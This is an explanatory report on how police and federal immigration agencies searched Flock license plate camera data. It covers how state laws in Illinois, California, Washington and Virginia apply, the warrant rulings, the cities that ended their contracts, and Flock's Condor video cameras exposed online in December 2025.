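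The researchers had to withdraw another example, in which a SeaTac officer had entered "bp" as the reason for a search. They had read it as a possible reference to the Border Patrol, but the city told them it meant the Bellevue police. They corrected the report but noted that they could not verify either reading.

Officers elsewhere ran far more side door searches. The audits of 19 Washington agencies contained thousands by police across the country, with reasons such as "ICE", "ERO" and "criminal alien". Only the Kittitas County sheriff and the police in Mount Vernon and Olympia had no documented searches of either kind. The researchers thought limiting access to agencies within the state had protected them. That explanation fits the two police departments better than Kittitas County, whose sharing report included outside agencies and whose audit covered only about a month.

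### Police who had not known

One of the police departments that 404 Media contacted in August said it had not known or understood that it was sharing data with CBP. Flock had assured a Colorado police chief that federal agencies had no access, but the chief later learned of the CBP pilot, according to a campaign site's summary of the 9NEWS report, Ban the Cams' *Flock admits federal immigration agents have direct access to tracking data* (2025). Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025) reports that the police chief in Mount Prospect, Illinois, had not known that the department was in National Lookup.

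These replies are believable. Departments that joined National Lookup had agreed to share widely, but Flock had told customers that DHS was not among the users. The company did not add a warning to the enrollment screen until April 2025, too late for departments that had already joined.

The Border Patrol appeared by name in the audits available to departments, but many departments apparently never looked. Several public records officers in Washington told the university researchers that nobody had asked for the audits before, and did not seem to know how to get them. The city of Sedro-Woolley refused a request because it had never run either report, so it said no records existed. Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila argued that network audits were not public records if their staff had not reviewed them.

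Some cities found out much later. WYSU (2026) reported that an audit in Columbus, Ohio, found in July 2026 that the Border Patrol, DHS and other federal agencies had searched the police department's data, but ICE had not.

### From search to arrest

Nobody outside the agencies can say how many of the CBP and HSI searches led to an immigration arrest, because Flock's audits do not record results. The University of Washington researchers requested more records about the local searches that might have helped ICE. Flock declined to tell Tau and Burke what type of data the two agencies had received, or how much.

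The outcome of one investigation is public, and that case did not concern immigration. According to EFF, a driver raised a middle finger at Border Patrol vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. An agent searched for the car's plate seven times and entered "assault on agent" as a reason. Federal prosecutors charged the driver in early August 2025. The agent already had the plate number, so it is unclear how much the cameras contributed. EFF also found three Border Patrol searches in June for a vehicle linked to "Portland Riots", with no known result.

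Court files may not supply the missing information. Tau and Burke describe a separate Border Patrol program that collects plate readings from its own hidden cameras and from other agencies, and flags drivers whose routes look suspicious. Agents then ask local police to stop the car for a minor traffic offense, which conceals the original tip. Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras. The reporters did not establish that searches from the Flock trial were used in this program. But if agents handled those searches the same way, an arrest report might list only a traffic violation.

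Searches during the Flock trials could have led to arrests, but neither CBP nor HSI has published a count. Producing one would require the agencies to match their searches to their arrest files. The University of Washington researchers have found that ICE's records often cite plate data as a way to identify and locate people. King 5, a Seattle television station, had already connected immigration arrests to federal searches of a different source, the state's database of drivers and vehicle owners.

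## State laws on sharing plate data and whether the searches broke them

Whether an immigration search was legal depends mainly on the state where the cameras stood. Illinois, California and Virginia have laws specifically for license plate readers. California and Washington have sanctuary laws, which limit how much state and local officials may help federal immigration enforcement. Those laws cover plate data along with other personal information.

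Most of the rules apply to the police department that holds the data rather than to the officer who searches it. If police in Houston search Illinois cameras for ICE, any violation is usually by the Illinois department that gave them access.

The table shows how the laws apply to the three kinds of search in Flock's logs. The answers are based on the wording of the laws, not on court rulings.

| Search | Illinois | California | Washington | Virginia |
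|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officer searches for ICE | Unclear under the plate reader law | Illegal if ICE gets the data | Illegal if ICE gets the data for a civil case | Illegal for a civil case |
| Out-of-state officer searches the state's cameras for ICE | Illegal for immigration cases | Illegal, though one city disputes this | No direct rule | Almost certainly illegal |
| Border Patrol searches directly | Unclear under the plate reader law | Illegal | Illegal for a civil case | Almost certainly illegal |

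### The purpose test in Illinois

Illinois's plate reader law, passed in 2023, took effect on January 1, 2024. It applies to anyone who owns or operates a plate reader, including private owners who share data with the police. *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, in the Illinois General Assembly's online code, bars them from giving "any state or local jurisdiction" access to plate data to enforce a law that permits detaining or investigating people because of their immigration status. The same ban covers laws that interfere with reproductive health care. Before sharing data with police in another state, an Illinois agency must get their written promise not to use it for these purposes.

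The searches of Danville's cameras that Dallas police marked "ICE+ERO" closely match what the law bans, because Dallas is a local jurisdiction and ERO is the part of ICE that handles deportations. Danville could still argue that it shared its data to catch criminals and never for immigration purposes. The law does not specify whether the purpose of the department sharing the data or the one searching it counts.

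The written promise is easier to check because it depends on whether Danville had one from Dallas, not on anyone's motives. An Illinois department in National Lookup would have needed such a promise from every out-of-state police agency that could search its cameras, potentially thousands.

Whether the Johnson County search broke Illinois law depends on its purpose. The law allows a search for a woman in medical danger, which is how the sheriff described this one. But the law was meant to keep Illinois data out of abortion investigations, and EFF's documents describe such an investigation. The logged reason is consistent with either account.

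Giannoulias, the Illinois secretary of state, called the search illegal. His office set out the allegations against Texas police in a press release on June 12, 2025, quoted by The Daily Illini (2025). The same day, Adams (2025) reported in *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* that the state was investigating a system in a northwest Chicago suburb over both immigration and abortion searches. Although Giannoulias blamed Texas police, the law places its duties on whoever holds the Illinois data and binds police in other states only through the promise they sign.

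CBP's direct access led to the state's most prominent accusation against Flock, but the law's wording covers that access less clearly. CBP is not a state or local jurisdiction. The law's definition of a law enforcement agency also leaves out federal agencies, so CBP would not have to sign the promise. Flock owns the cameras, so the ban may well apply to the company, but it does not clearly forbid giving a federal agency access.

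The same gap exists when an Illinois officer looks up a car for ICE. But the search could still be illegal, because another Illinois law, the TRUST Act, restricts police help with civil immigration enforcement.

Illinois's plate reader law contains no penalty and gives drivers no right to sue. But the state's accusations led Flock to cut off CBP's access and limit out-of-state searches of Illinois cameras.

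### California's limit on who can receive plate data

California's SB 34, passed in 2015, allows a public agency to share plate data only with another public agency, and only where other laws permit it. The purpose of the search does not matter, so police who give ICE plate data without a court order violate the law whether the case involves murder or deportation.

A direct search by the Border Patrol is therefore illegal whatever reason the agent enters. A California officer who runs a search for ICE breaks the law by passing on the result. Flock's logs record the search but not any phone call or email that follows. An officer who entered "ICE" as the reason probably shared the result, but the 64,000 vague entries in the Riverside County log don't show why the searches were run or who, if anyone, received the results.

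Whether sharing plate data violates SB 54, the California Values Act of 2017, depends on the purpose. The law bars state and local police from using money or staff for immigration enforcement, including by sharing nonpublic personal information. Police may still join federal task forces that mainly pursue other crimes. SB 34 is stricter about plate data because it has no exception for such task forces.

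California's SB 34 and SB 54 have led to few public penalties, but they have changed what police do. Residents of Marin County sued their sheriff for sharing plate data with hundreds of federal and out-of-state agencies, including ICE and CBP. According to EFF, the sheriff agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop sharing the data outside California to comply with both laws. inewsource (2025) reported that the county also paid $49,000 in attorney fees.

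San Diego police shared plate data with federal agencies 62 times in 2024. They stopped sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies in June 2025, after the state attorney general's office warned that they were probably breaking the law, Hansen-White reported.

### The suit against El Cajon

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, on October 3, 2025, after it refused to stop sharing plate data. His office had told all police agencies in an October 2023 bulletin that SB 34 bars sharing the data with federal and out-of-state agencies. It repeated this to El Cajon by letter in August 2024 and by phone in June 2025. The city did not reply to a final letter in August 2025, according to his office's brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*.

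In January 2026, El Cajon was still sharing data with more than 100 state and local agencies outside California, including police and sheriffs in Florida, Tennessee and Louisiana. Its cameras had detected more than 682,000 vehicles in the previous 30 days.

News reports described the allegation against El Cajon differently. CalMatters (2025) reported that the city shared data with agencies in more than two dozen states, while The Record's *California AG sues city for allowing out-of-state searches of license plate reader* described El Cajon officers running searches for police in 26 states. The state's brief mainly describes outside agencies with their own access. Bonta interprets SB 34 as forbidding both practices.

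The dispute is about what counts as a "public agency". SB 34 defines it as "the state, any city, county, or city and county" and their agencies, including law enforcement. El Cajon believes this includes police in other states but accepts that it does not include federal agencies. inewsource reported that the city has also defended its sharing by pointing to arrests in Florida and Texas. Those arrests may show that the sharing was useful, but they do not help settle what the law means.

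Escondido, another city in the region, gave the same reading of the law in 2022. It later changed its practice, according to inewsource.

Bonta's office has the stronger argument. The definition of "public agency" refers to "the state", which in a California statute normally means California. An earlier draft covered "every state agency and every local agency", and legislators changed the wording in July 2015. SB 34 also requires a public agency to take comments at a public meeting before it starts using plate readers. California cannot order the police in Texas to hold such a meeting, so "public agency" probably does not include them.

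The phrase "any city, county" gives El Cajon some support, since by itself it has no geographic limit. The state's brief cites SB 274, a 2025 bill that would have confirmed Bonta's interpretation, but the governor vetoed it, and a later legislature's failed bill is poor evidence of what legislators intended in 2015.

The case concerns immigration mainly because agencies that receive plate data can pass it on. El Cajon could refuse every federal request and still give data to a Florida sheriff who shares it with ICE. The state makes this argument in its brief, and the Danville log shows that local police did run searches on behalf of immigration agents.

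Bonta is asking the court to declare that SB 34 bars the sharing and to order that it stop. He is not seeking a fine. The court scheduled a hearing for February 19, 2026. The suit was still in progress in October, according to *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026).

### Washington's rule for noncriminal cases

The Keep Washington Working Act of 2019 bars state and local police from giving federal immigration authorities nonpublic personal information in noncriminal matters unless the law requires it. The act does not mention plate readers. It sets no fine and gives individuals no express right to sue.

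Under Washington law, the two Yakima County searches with ICE as the reason were legal if ICE was investigating a crime, but giving ICE the results for a civil deportation case would have broken the law.

Even a more specific reason may not show whether a search was part of a criminal case. Border Patrol agents typed "immigration" for some of their searches of Washington cameras, but immigration cases can be criminal. For example, a person who returns to the country after deportation can face federal prosecution. "Narcotics trafficking" suggests a criminal case, but "targeting" is too vague to classify.

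Eight Washington agencies had explicitly shared their cameras with the Border Patrol. This gave agents continuing access, and the departments could not allow criminal searches while refusing civil ones. Any civil search would have put them in breach of the act, even if most searches were lawful. The ten departments that had given no explicit permission have a better defense, because they could argue that they did not "provide" information if they did not know the Border Patrol could search for it.

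The act does not directly address searches by police from other states. A Texas officer who looks up a car for ICE does not normally work for a federal immigration authority. Officers with delegated immigration powers under the 287(g) program are a harder case because they act for DHS while using those powers.

The Skagit County Superior Court found that Flock images are public records even when the company stores them for a city, EFF reported. The ruling makes it easier for residents to find out what the cameras collect. But because the Keep Washington Working Act protects only nonpublic information, a police department could argue that it is allowed to give ICE any Flock image that the public can request.

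### Virginia's list of permitted searches

Virginia took a different approach in 2025 by listing what police may do with plate readers and banning everything else. Under *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, in the Code of Virginia, they may search plate data only for the following:

- a criminal investigation, if officers reasonably suspect a violation of Virginia law or a local ordinance
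- an active investigation into a missing or endangered person
- an active investigation into a person associated with human trafficking

This list does not include civil immigration cases, or federal crimes unless the same conduct also breaks Virginia law. Police could therefore help HSI find a suspected trafficker, but they could not look up a car simply because its owner had overstayed a visa.

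The purpose of a search still matters, but it is harder for officers to hide because each search record must include the user's name, the plate or other search terms, the specific purpose and a case number or call for service. For a criminal investigation, the record must also include the type of offense, so "investigation" alone would not be enough. Police departments must audit their searches at least every 30 days and report totals to the state police each year.

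Virginia exempts both the plate data and the search logs from its freedom of information law, so the public cannot inspect them. In other states, records requests for the logs revealed the immigration searches. Virginians have to rely on the annual reports and on police departments checking their own searches.

Virginia law lets police share plate data with other law enforcement agencies that follow the same rules, but not with the databases of other states, the federal government or private companies. Its definition of a law enforcement agency comes from another part of the state code and mainly covers Virginia's state and local forces. That almost certainly rules out searches by Texas police and the Border Patrol.

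The law may allow some immigration enforcement through hotlists. Police can receive alerts about people with outstanding warrants, and the law does not specify whether those warrants include ICE's administrative warrants.

Virginia has the clearest penalties. Anyone who willfully searches for a forbidden purpose, or shares data in violation of the law, commits a Class 1 misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail. Virginia prosecutors also cannot use evidence from an illegal search. That ban applies only to the state, so it does not stop the federal government from using the evidence in immigration court. The law does not give drivers a right to sue.

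The law also cannot apply to searches made before it took effect, which may exclude many of the immigration searches that the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism found.

### Private suits

SB 34 is unusual because it lets individuals sue. A person harmed by a violation can seek at least $2,500 in damages from someone who knowingly caused the harm, plus attorney fees and a court order.

A July 2026 ruling made such suits harder to win. In a class action against Digital Recognition Network, which supplies plate readers, a state appeals court held that collecting plate data is not in itself a harm, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds that license plate data collection alone* (2026). A driver whose plate appears in a police database would therefore have to show further injury.

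Proving actual harm may be very difficult for a driver whose data went to an immigration agency. Flock's logs do not record results, so people have no easy way to learn that ICE located them through a plate reader. The ACLU's California affiliates and EFF asked the California Supreme Court to review the appeals court's decision. They argue that the appeals court added an "actual harm" requirement that undermines a law meant to prevent mass collection (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*).

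Plaintiffs have also sued cities directly. A suit filed against San Diego and its police department on September 29, 2026 seeks to stop them from using plate readers at all. The suit describes a network of at least 500 cameras, according to City News Service's *San Diego, SDPD sued over automated license plate readers* (2026).

### Bills in 2025 and 2026

Virginia's law was still in the state code in September 2026. Besides limiting searches and sharing, it requires police to delete plate data after 21 days and search logs after two years, unless the records are needed for an investigation or court case.

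In September 2025, California legislators passed SB 274, which would have required police to delete most plate data after 60 days and the state to conduct random audits of police searches. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Bonta's brief attributes the veto to the budget, but WTOP's *California sues, says El Cajon police are illegally sharing license plate info* (2025) reports that Newsom thought the restrictions would impede criminal investigations.

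Without a state limit, some California police have kept data for much longer. In San Jose, for example, they could keep it for up to a year, according to the brief.

Two Illinois bills proposed changes to the 2023 law. Senator Laura Fine introduced *SB2712* in October 2025 as part of a wider package on immigration enforcement in schools and other places. Senator Laura Murphy introduced *SB3257* in February 2026 to redefine plate readers and regulate how long police may keep the data. The law's published text does not include amendments from either bill.

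Deletion limits would have affected only some of the searches in the logs. The sooner plate data is deleted, the less of a driver's past movements an officer can see. But a search on ICE's behalf can still find sightings from the day before, and a hotlist alert goes out as soon as the car passes a camera.

The federal government has challenged some state laws that restrict help with immigration enforcement. In *United States v. Colorado*, the Trump administration is contesting four Colorado laws and two Denver policies, some of which limit sharing noncitizens' personal information. California and other states filed a brief defending Colorado in November 2026, according to *Attorney General Bonta Continues to Defend Laws That Restrict the Use* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

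A separate federal statute prevents states from restricting the exchange of information about a person's immigration status. It does not obviously cover records of where a car has been, so state limits on sharing plate data may be easier to defend than a ban on telling ICE whether someone is a citizen.

### Whether police need a warrant

State sharing laws apply alongside the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Courts have generally held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, because anyone can see a passing car. Opponents of plate readers argue that a database is different because it lets police reconstruct weeks of a person's movements. In 2018, the US Supreme Court required a warrant for a comparable history from cellphone records.

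In 2024, a circuit court judge in Norfolk, Virginia, accepted this argument and excluded evidence that police had obtained from Flock cameras without a warrant. That ruling did not bind other courts. The Institute for Justice then challenged Norfolk's cameras in federal court, where a judge ruled for the city in January 2026, finding that the cameras did not capture enough of drivers' movements to require a warrant. The Institute for Justice (2026) still listed the suit as active that August, along with its federal case against San Jose.

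A federal judge in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion on September 30, 2026, ruling that a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional. A Tulsa County sheriff's deputy had seen a car with a California plate and looked it up in Flock before he had any reason to suspect the driver of a crime. The search returned more than 50 records of the car's movements around the country over a month, according to *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows* (Gougherty, 2026). The deputy later stopped the car for traffic violations and held the driver to wait for a drug-sniffing dog.

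Judge Sara Hill found that the search violated the Fourth Amendment and excluded the evidence it produced. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and noted that the records could reveal visits to doctors or lawyers. Hill acknowledged that nearly every earlier court had ruled the other way. Neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court above her had decided whether searching a plate database requires a warrant.

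Two days later, a California judge dismissed a state suit against San Jose by two nonprofits, including an immigrant rights organization. They had argued that warrantless searches of the city's plate data violated the state constitution. The judge followed an earlier California appeals decision about drivers on public streets (Menconi, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*, 2026). San Jose had argued in its *Defendants' Reply to Plaintiffs' Opposition to Demurrer to Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) that drivers have "no general expectation of privacy in a vehicle's location".

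The nonprofits plan to appeal. Their lawyers argue that the judge ignored Supreme Court decisions about collecting a person's data over time, including a June 2026 decision on location data (Nishar and Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*). San Jose's separate federal case was still in progress in October.

If higher courts adopted Hill's view, police and federal agents in every state would need a warrant for long location histories, whatever reason they entered for the search. This would affect deportations less than criminal cases, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government can generally use illegally obtained evidence in deportation hearings. A person might therefore prove that a plate search was unconstitutional and still lose the case.

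## The first cities to leave, June to December 2025

Cities could stop sharing plate data without a court ruling by ending their contracts with Flock. The Institute for Justice lists about 20 local governments that did so between June and December 2025, around half of them in December. Some other cities kept their contracts but switched off the cameras during a review, while others left the cameras running and shared the data with fewer agencies.

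News reports often count these responses together. NPR counted at least 30 places that had "either deactivated their Flock cameras or canceled their contracts" since the start of 2025, according to The New Republic's *The Nationwide Revolt Against Flock Safety Cameras*. An article based on NPR's count, *Cities Are Shredding Their AI Surveillance Contracts en Masse*, gives the same figure for cancellations alone. SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras* lists Denver among Flock's lost contracts, although the mayor had kept the city's cameras. The Institute for Justice leaves out pauses and cities that only changed supplier.

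| City | Decision in 2025 | Who decided | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | Let the program lapse, June | City manager, before a council vote | 40 fixed, hundreds on police vehicles |
| Oak Park, Illinois | Ended the contract, August 5 | Village board, with four trustees leading the majority | 8 |
| Evanston, Illinois | Ended the contract, August 26 | City and police department | 19 |
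| Redmond, Washington | Switched off the cameras, November | Council, 5–0 | 24 |
| San Marcos, Texas | Let the contract lapse, December 2 | Council, 3–3 on renewal | 14 when adopted in 2022 |
| Eugene, Oregon | Paused in October, ended the contract December 5 | Council, 8–0 for a pause; police chief for the ending | 57 |
| Flagstaff, Arizona | Ended the contract, December | Council, unanimous | 32 |

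### The DeFlock map and local campaigns

Organized opposition to the cameras began before the immigration searches became public. In 2024, Will Freeman, a software engineer, was moving from Washington state to Alabama when he noticed black poles with cameras and solar panels along the road. He told 404 Media that he photographed one and that an image search led him to Flock's website (*The Open Source Project DeFlock Is Mapping License Plate Surveillance Cameras*). That October he launched DeFlock, a website where volunteers map plate readers from any manufacturer.

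By February 2025 the DeFlock map showed more than 16,000 cameras, over a third of them Flock's, according to EFF's *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* (2025). DeFlock stores the locations in OpenStreetMap, a public map that anyone can edit. Freeman explains in *Why we use OpenStreetMap* that others could rebuild DeFlock from this data if his site shut down.

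On January 30, 2025, Matz (2025), a lawyer for Flock, gave Freeman five days to confirm that he would stop using the name "DeFlock" for his site. She argued that the name made every camera on the site's map look like Flock's, and that the site gave a false impression of the security of Flock's products. The site had linked to an article about a security flaw in Motorola's plate readers.

Matz accused Freeman of false advertising and of trademark dilution, which means weakening or tarnishing a famous brand. 404 Media's *Flock Threatens Open Source Developer Mapping Its Surveillance Cameras* points out that she did not allege infringement, which would have required Flock to show that consumers were likely to confuse the two names. Two weeks later, EFF (2025) refused the demands on Freeman's behalf. Its lawyer replied that federal dilution law exempts noncommercial use and criticism of a trademark's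 owner, which is a strong defense for a free website whose name criticizes Flock. Freeman kept the name. In an interview later that year, Langley called DeFlock a "terroristic organization".

Freeman later added advice about approaching city councils and helped residents organize, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man's curiosity* (2026). By early 2026 his site listed 15 local groups, and he estimated there were 30. Many use "DeFlock" in their names, but they operate independently of him.

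Local campaigners circulated petitions, spoke at council meetings and requested Flock's logs. In Washington state, a records request for the King County Housing Authority's audit data turned up apparent immigration searches and a search for someone who had sought an abortion. The authority had been testing cameras at five of its 95 subsidized properties. It switched them off in mid-September, according to *Washington Cities Question Use of License Plate Readers Citing Federal Overreach* (Sundberg, 2025).

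Requests like this worked only where officials released the logs. Sundberg quotes a lawyer's email telling the city of Prosser that a city had no duty to create an audit report it had never run, and that most were refusing requests for network audits. This advice gave cities a reason not to run reports that could have revealed federal searches.

### Austin's program lapses

Austin acted a week after 404 Media published its report on the Danville searches, but a local audit also played a large part. In May, the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) recommended that the city change its Flock contract to prevent unauthorized data sharing. The police had run the cameras as a pilot program since March 2024, and the council was due to vote on June 5 on whether to continue it indefinitely.

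Two days before the vote, dozens of people came to City Hall to oppose the program. Council members Mike Siegel and Zo Qadri already wanted to end it. The Austin Monitor's *Council divided on reader program* (2025) reported that Natasha Harper-Madison and Krista Laine were uneasy about keeping it while ICE arrests were rising.

City Manager T.C. Broadnax withdrew the proposal that evening, citing residents' concerns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin's automatic license plate reader program will end June 30*. The program ended on June 30 without a council vote. The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025) reported that the program had led to 165 arrests. Flock did not supply all of Austin's cameras. In March, the police had approved a contract with a competitor, Axon, for more than 200 cameras on police vehicles.

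### Oak Park and Evanston

The link to the disclosures is clearer in Illinois. Oak Park, a Chicago suburb, had renewed its Flock contract in 2024 by one vote. Its police searched the data only for a few violent crimes, and by June 2025 agencies in other states needed the police chief's permission to search it.

These limits did not keep out immigration searches. The Wednesday Journal's *Oak Park terminates Flock license plate reader contract* (2025) reports that a police review found 28 statewide searches in January that included Oak Park's data and gave an immigration violation as the reason. The review attributed them to officers in Palos Heights, another suburb, but the DEA agent who used a Palos Heights officer's password probably ran them. A rule for out-of-state agencies would not have blocked an Illinois account.

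Oak Park trustees Jim Taglia and Cory Wesley proposed switching the cameras off for 90 days. Wesley agreed that "the potential for harm is real" but wanted to hear more from the police first. Trustee Jenna Leving Jacobson objected that a pause would not stop Flock from using the data it already had, including to train its AI. The board canceled the contract on August 5. Village President Vicki Scaman voted for cancellation once the outcome was clear, but complained that the board had not properly consulted its staff.

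Evanston switched off its Flock cameras on August 26, the day after Giannoulias announced his audit findings and Langley admitted to the federal pilots. The city called both "deeply troubling" in *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). It also gave notice that the contract would end on September 26. Until then, its police could still search other agencies' data, though Evanston shared none of its own.

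Flock took down 15 of the cameras in early September, but SlashGear reported that residents soon found cameras back in place, some near their old locations and others of different models. The city sent Flock a cease-and-desist letter. In late August, Flock had told Chicago's ABC7 that it hoped to win back both suburbs (Markoff, Tressel and Jones, 2025, *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*).

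### Pauses in Washington state

After the University of Washington report came out in October, several cities in the state switched off their cameras but kept their contracts. Lynnwood police turned off all 25 of theirs on October 30. The chief called the cameras "invaluable" but said the police also had to keep the public's trust, KIRO 7 reported.

On November 3, Redmond's council recommended shutting down the city's Flock cameras, and the police did so two days later. The council then voted 5–0 to formalize the suspension, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Redmond, WA City Council Suspends Flock Safety License Plate Reader Program*. ICE had recently arrested several people in Redmond, some near the cameras, but nobody has shown that plate data led agents to them. The City of Redmond (2026) says no federal agency had access to its system. Redmond was also not among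 the 18 agencies whose cameras the university researchers found open to the Border Patrol.

KIRO 7 traced the concern in Redmond to nearby Auburn, where officials had discovered that the Border Patrol had accessed the city's cameras without permission. The university report contradicts part of that account, because it lists Auburn among the agencies that had specifically shared their data with the Border Patrol.

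Redmond's cameras were still off in March 2026, but its contract runs until June 2027, so the city could turn them back on. Other pauses have become permanent. Woodburn, Oregon, suspended its cameras for at least 60 days and ended its contract in June 2026, after an audit revealed ICE access, according to the Institute for Justice.

The Washington cities of Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley switched off their cameras while they waited for the Skagit County ruling on public access to Flock images. Counting them as part of the immigration backlash would exaggerate its size.

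### How Eugene's pause became a cancellation

Police in Eugene, Oregon, began installing their cameras in May 2025 without a public announcement or a council vote. They paid for them with a state grant to fight organized retail theft and had National Lookup turned on from the start. Most residents first learned of the cameras from a newspaper article, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Timeline the brief troubled history of Flock cameras in Eugene Springfield* (2025).

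On July 1 the police left National Lookup and allowed only Oregon agencies to access their data. Residents still feared that ICE could use it. A group called Eyes Off Eugene started a petition, and in September nearly 40 people spoke against the cameras at a council meeting. The police responded that the system had been instrumental in 64 cases and had led to 43 arrests in four months.

At a work session on October 8, Councilor Eliza Kashinsky proposed directing the city manager to turn the cameras off. She argued that Flock would still control the data under the city's revised contract. Councilor Greg Evans recalled that local police had collected pictures of Black residents in the 1980s. He proposed that the council instead recommend a pause, leaving the decision to the manager. All eight councilors agreed, according to minutes from the Eugene City Council (2025). The manager announced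 the shutdown five days later.

On December 3, Ky Fireside of Eyes Off Eugene checked the police department's transparency portal. Because the cameras were paused, it should have shown no vehicles for the previous 30 days, but it listed nearly 8,500. Fireside emailed the mayor and council, and officials forwarded the message to the city's police auditor. Two days after the email, Police Chief Chris Skinner ended the contract. He said he did so because a camera had been active during the pause, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock activated camera during pause, chief says, pushing city to axe contract* (2025).

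Flock spokesperson Holly Beilin said the cause was a maintenance order. Each camera has a separate computer that kept running maintenance software during the pause. The system automatically sent a technician, whose repairs turned two cameras back on. Beilin said pauses had been so rare that Flock had no procedure for blocking such orders, but it had since added one.

A similar mistake in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes this explanation more credible. The city had removed 16 Flock cameras in late October, but in late November Flock's technicians installed two more because of an old work order that should have been canceled. The City of Cambridge (2025) ended its contract over what it called a "material breach of our trust".

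Eugene's neighbor Springfield had installed 25 cameras in September and promised to keep them off until it had consulted residents. In November its police department reported that one had briefly turned on. The department announced the end of its contract within an hour of Eugene's announcement.

Fear of immigration enforcement drove much of the opposition in Eugene, but police said the federal searches they disclosed involved mail fraud, postal robbery and drugs. Police found in November that the Postal Inspection Service and ATF had run these national searches, which included the city's cameras, in May and June. Skinner still wanted plate readers and planned to consider a new proposal.

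Flagstaff Mayor Becky Daggett said council members also thought plate readers could help solve crimes but had "so many questions" about Flock, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Flagstaff deactivates all 32 Flock Safety cameras following council vote*. The city's police had already banned using the cameras for federal immigration enforcement.

San Marcos, Texas, left Flock after its council split evenly on a one-year contract extension, with one member abstaining. The city had already sent a nonrenewal notice on November 20, so the tie let the contract lapse, The Austin Chronicle reported.

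### Cities that kept their cameras

The council in Edgewater, Colorado, discussed its Flock cameras for nearly 90 minutes on August 19, 2025. One speaker wanted to stop using them because of ICE's arrests. The council agreed without a formal vote to keep the cameras for now and continue watching events locally and nationally, according to the Edgewater Echo's *License plate technology* (2025).

Police in Springfield, Illinois, kept Flock after the same state audit that led Evanston to leave. Chief Joe Behl said the technology had helped close cases. Illinois Times reported that the city had 83 cameras installed under its 2021 contract, at a cost of $207,000 a year. San Diego's council voted 5–3 on December 9 to approve policies for the continued use of its plate readers. The vote was part of a review of 54 police technologies (Figueroa, 2025, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance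 Camera Network*).

Other agencies kept their cameras but limited who could search the plate data. In October the sheriff of Tompkins County, New York, stopped sharing data with counties that partner with ICE. Cleveland police cut off ICE access and immigration searches in November, according to Cleveland Scene's *Cleveland City Council warily approves Flock Safety renewal*.

OPB's *Yakima organization urging city leaders to turn off Flock traffic cameras* (2025) reported that police in Yakima, Washington, had shared their cameras with the Border Patrol and HSI in May but were sharing only within the state by November. This shuts out federal accounts and police in other states, but Washington officers can still run searches for immigration agencies.

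## Condor cameras left open on the internet, December 2025

Cities that kept Flock but limited their data sharing relied on the company to prevent all other access. On December 22, 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that anyone could watch at least 60 of Flock's video cameras online without a password. Outsiders could also download the previous 30 days of recordings, change settings, read log files and run diagnostics.

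Condor cameras are a different product from the fixed plate readers in the immigration dispute. They record video and can pan, tilt and zoom. Police can control them manually or set them to follow people and zoom in on their faces automatically.

### What the open feeds showed

Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, discovered the feeds and told Jon Gaines, a security researcher who had already found flaws in Flock's plate readers. They took their findings to 404 Media. One of its reporters stood in front of two of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone, and colleagues hundreds of miles away could see him too. Jordan did a similar test on a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia. The reporter also read cities' contracts for Condors and matched some of the feeds to their locations.

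404 Media saw Condors on the feeds zoom in on a woman walking her dog and follow a man through a Macy's parking lot. Another camera showed children on playground swings. In Brookhaven, a camera tracked a man on rollerblades, who appeared on a second camera minutes later. The picture was sharp enough to show what he was watching on his phone.

Jordan said he used the recordings to identify specific people. In WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, he described learning that a woman "walks alone on this forest trail at 7 p.m." A month of recordings can reveal habits that a brief look at a live feed would not. Even someone who found a feed on its last day online could have downloaded the whole month of video.

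*Flock Exposed* (2025), published by the police trade site Law Officer, put the total at nearly 70 devices, many of them Condors. This figure is consistent with 404 Media's count of at least 60.

### Flock's explanation

The next day, Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) said that a troubleshooting interface on a "very small number" of Condors had been temporarily accessible on the internet. Flock said it had corrected the problem, updated the affected devices and notified the customers concerned. It also said the interface gave no access to customer accounts, Flock's cloud or its search tools, and that no plate readers were affected.

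Flock also told police departments that the cameras were part of a routine test of how its devices worked with cellular carriers, according to an email WPTV obtained through a records request. This is plausible, but police were also using at least some of the cameras every day. One was in downtown Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and belonged to the city's public safety camera system, according to *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras* (Nieland, 2025).

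Flock contacted Cedar Rapids police that week, which also supports its claim that it notified customers. But Jordan published his video that Monday, so it is unclear whether Flock would have told the city without the publicity. It is also unclear how long the Cedar Rapids feed was open.

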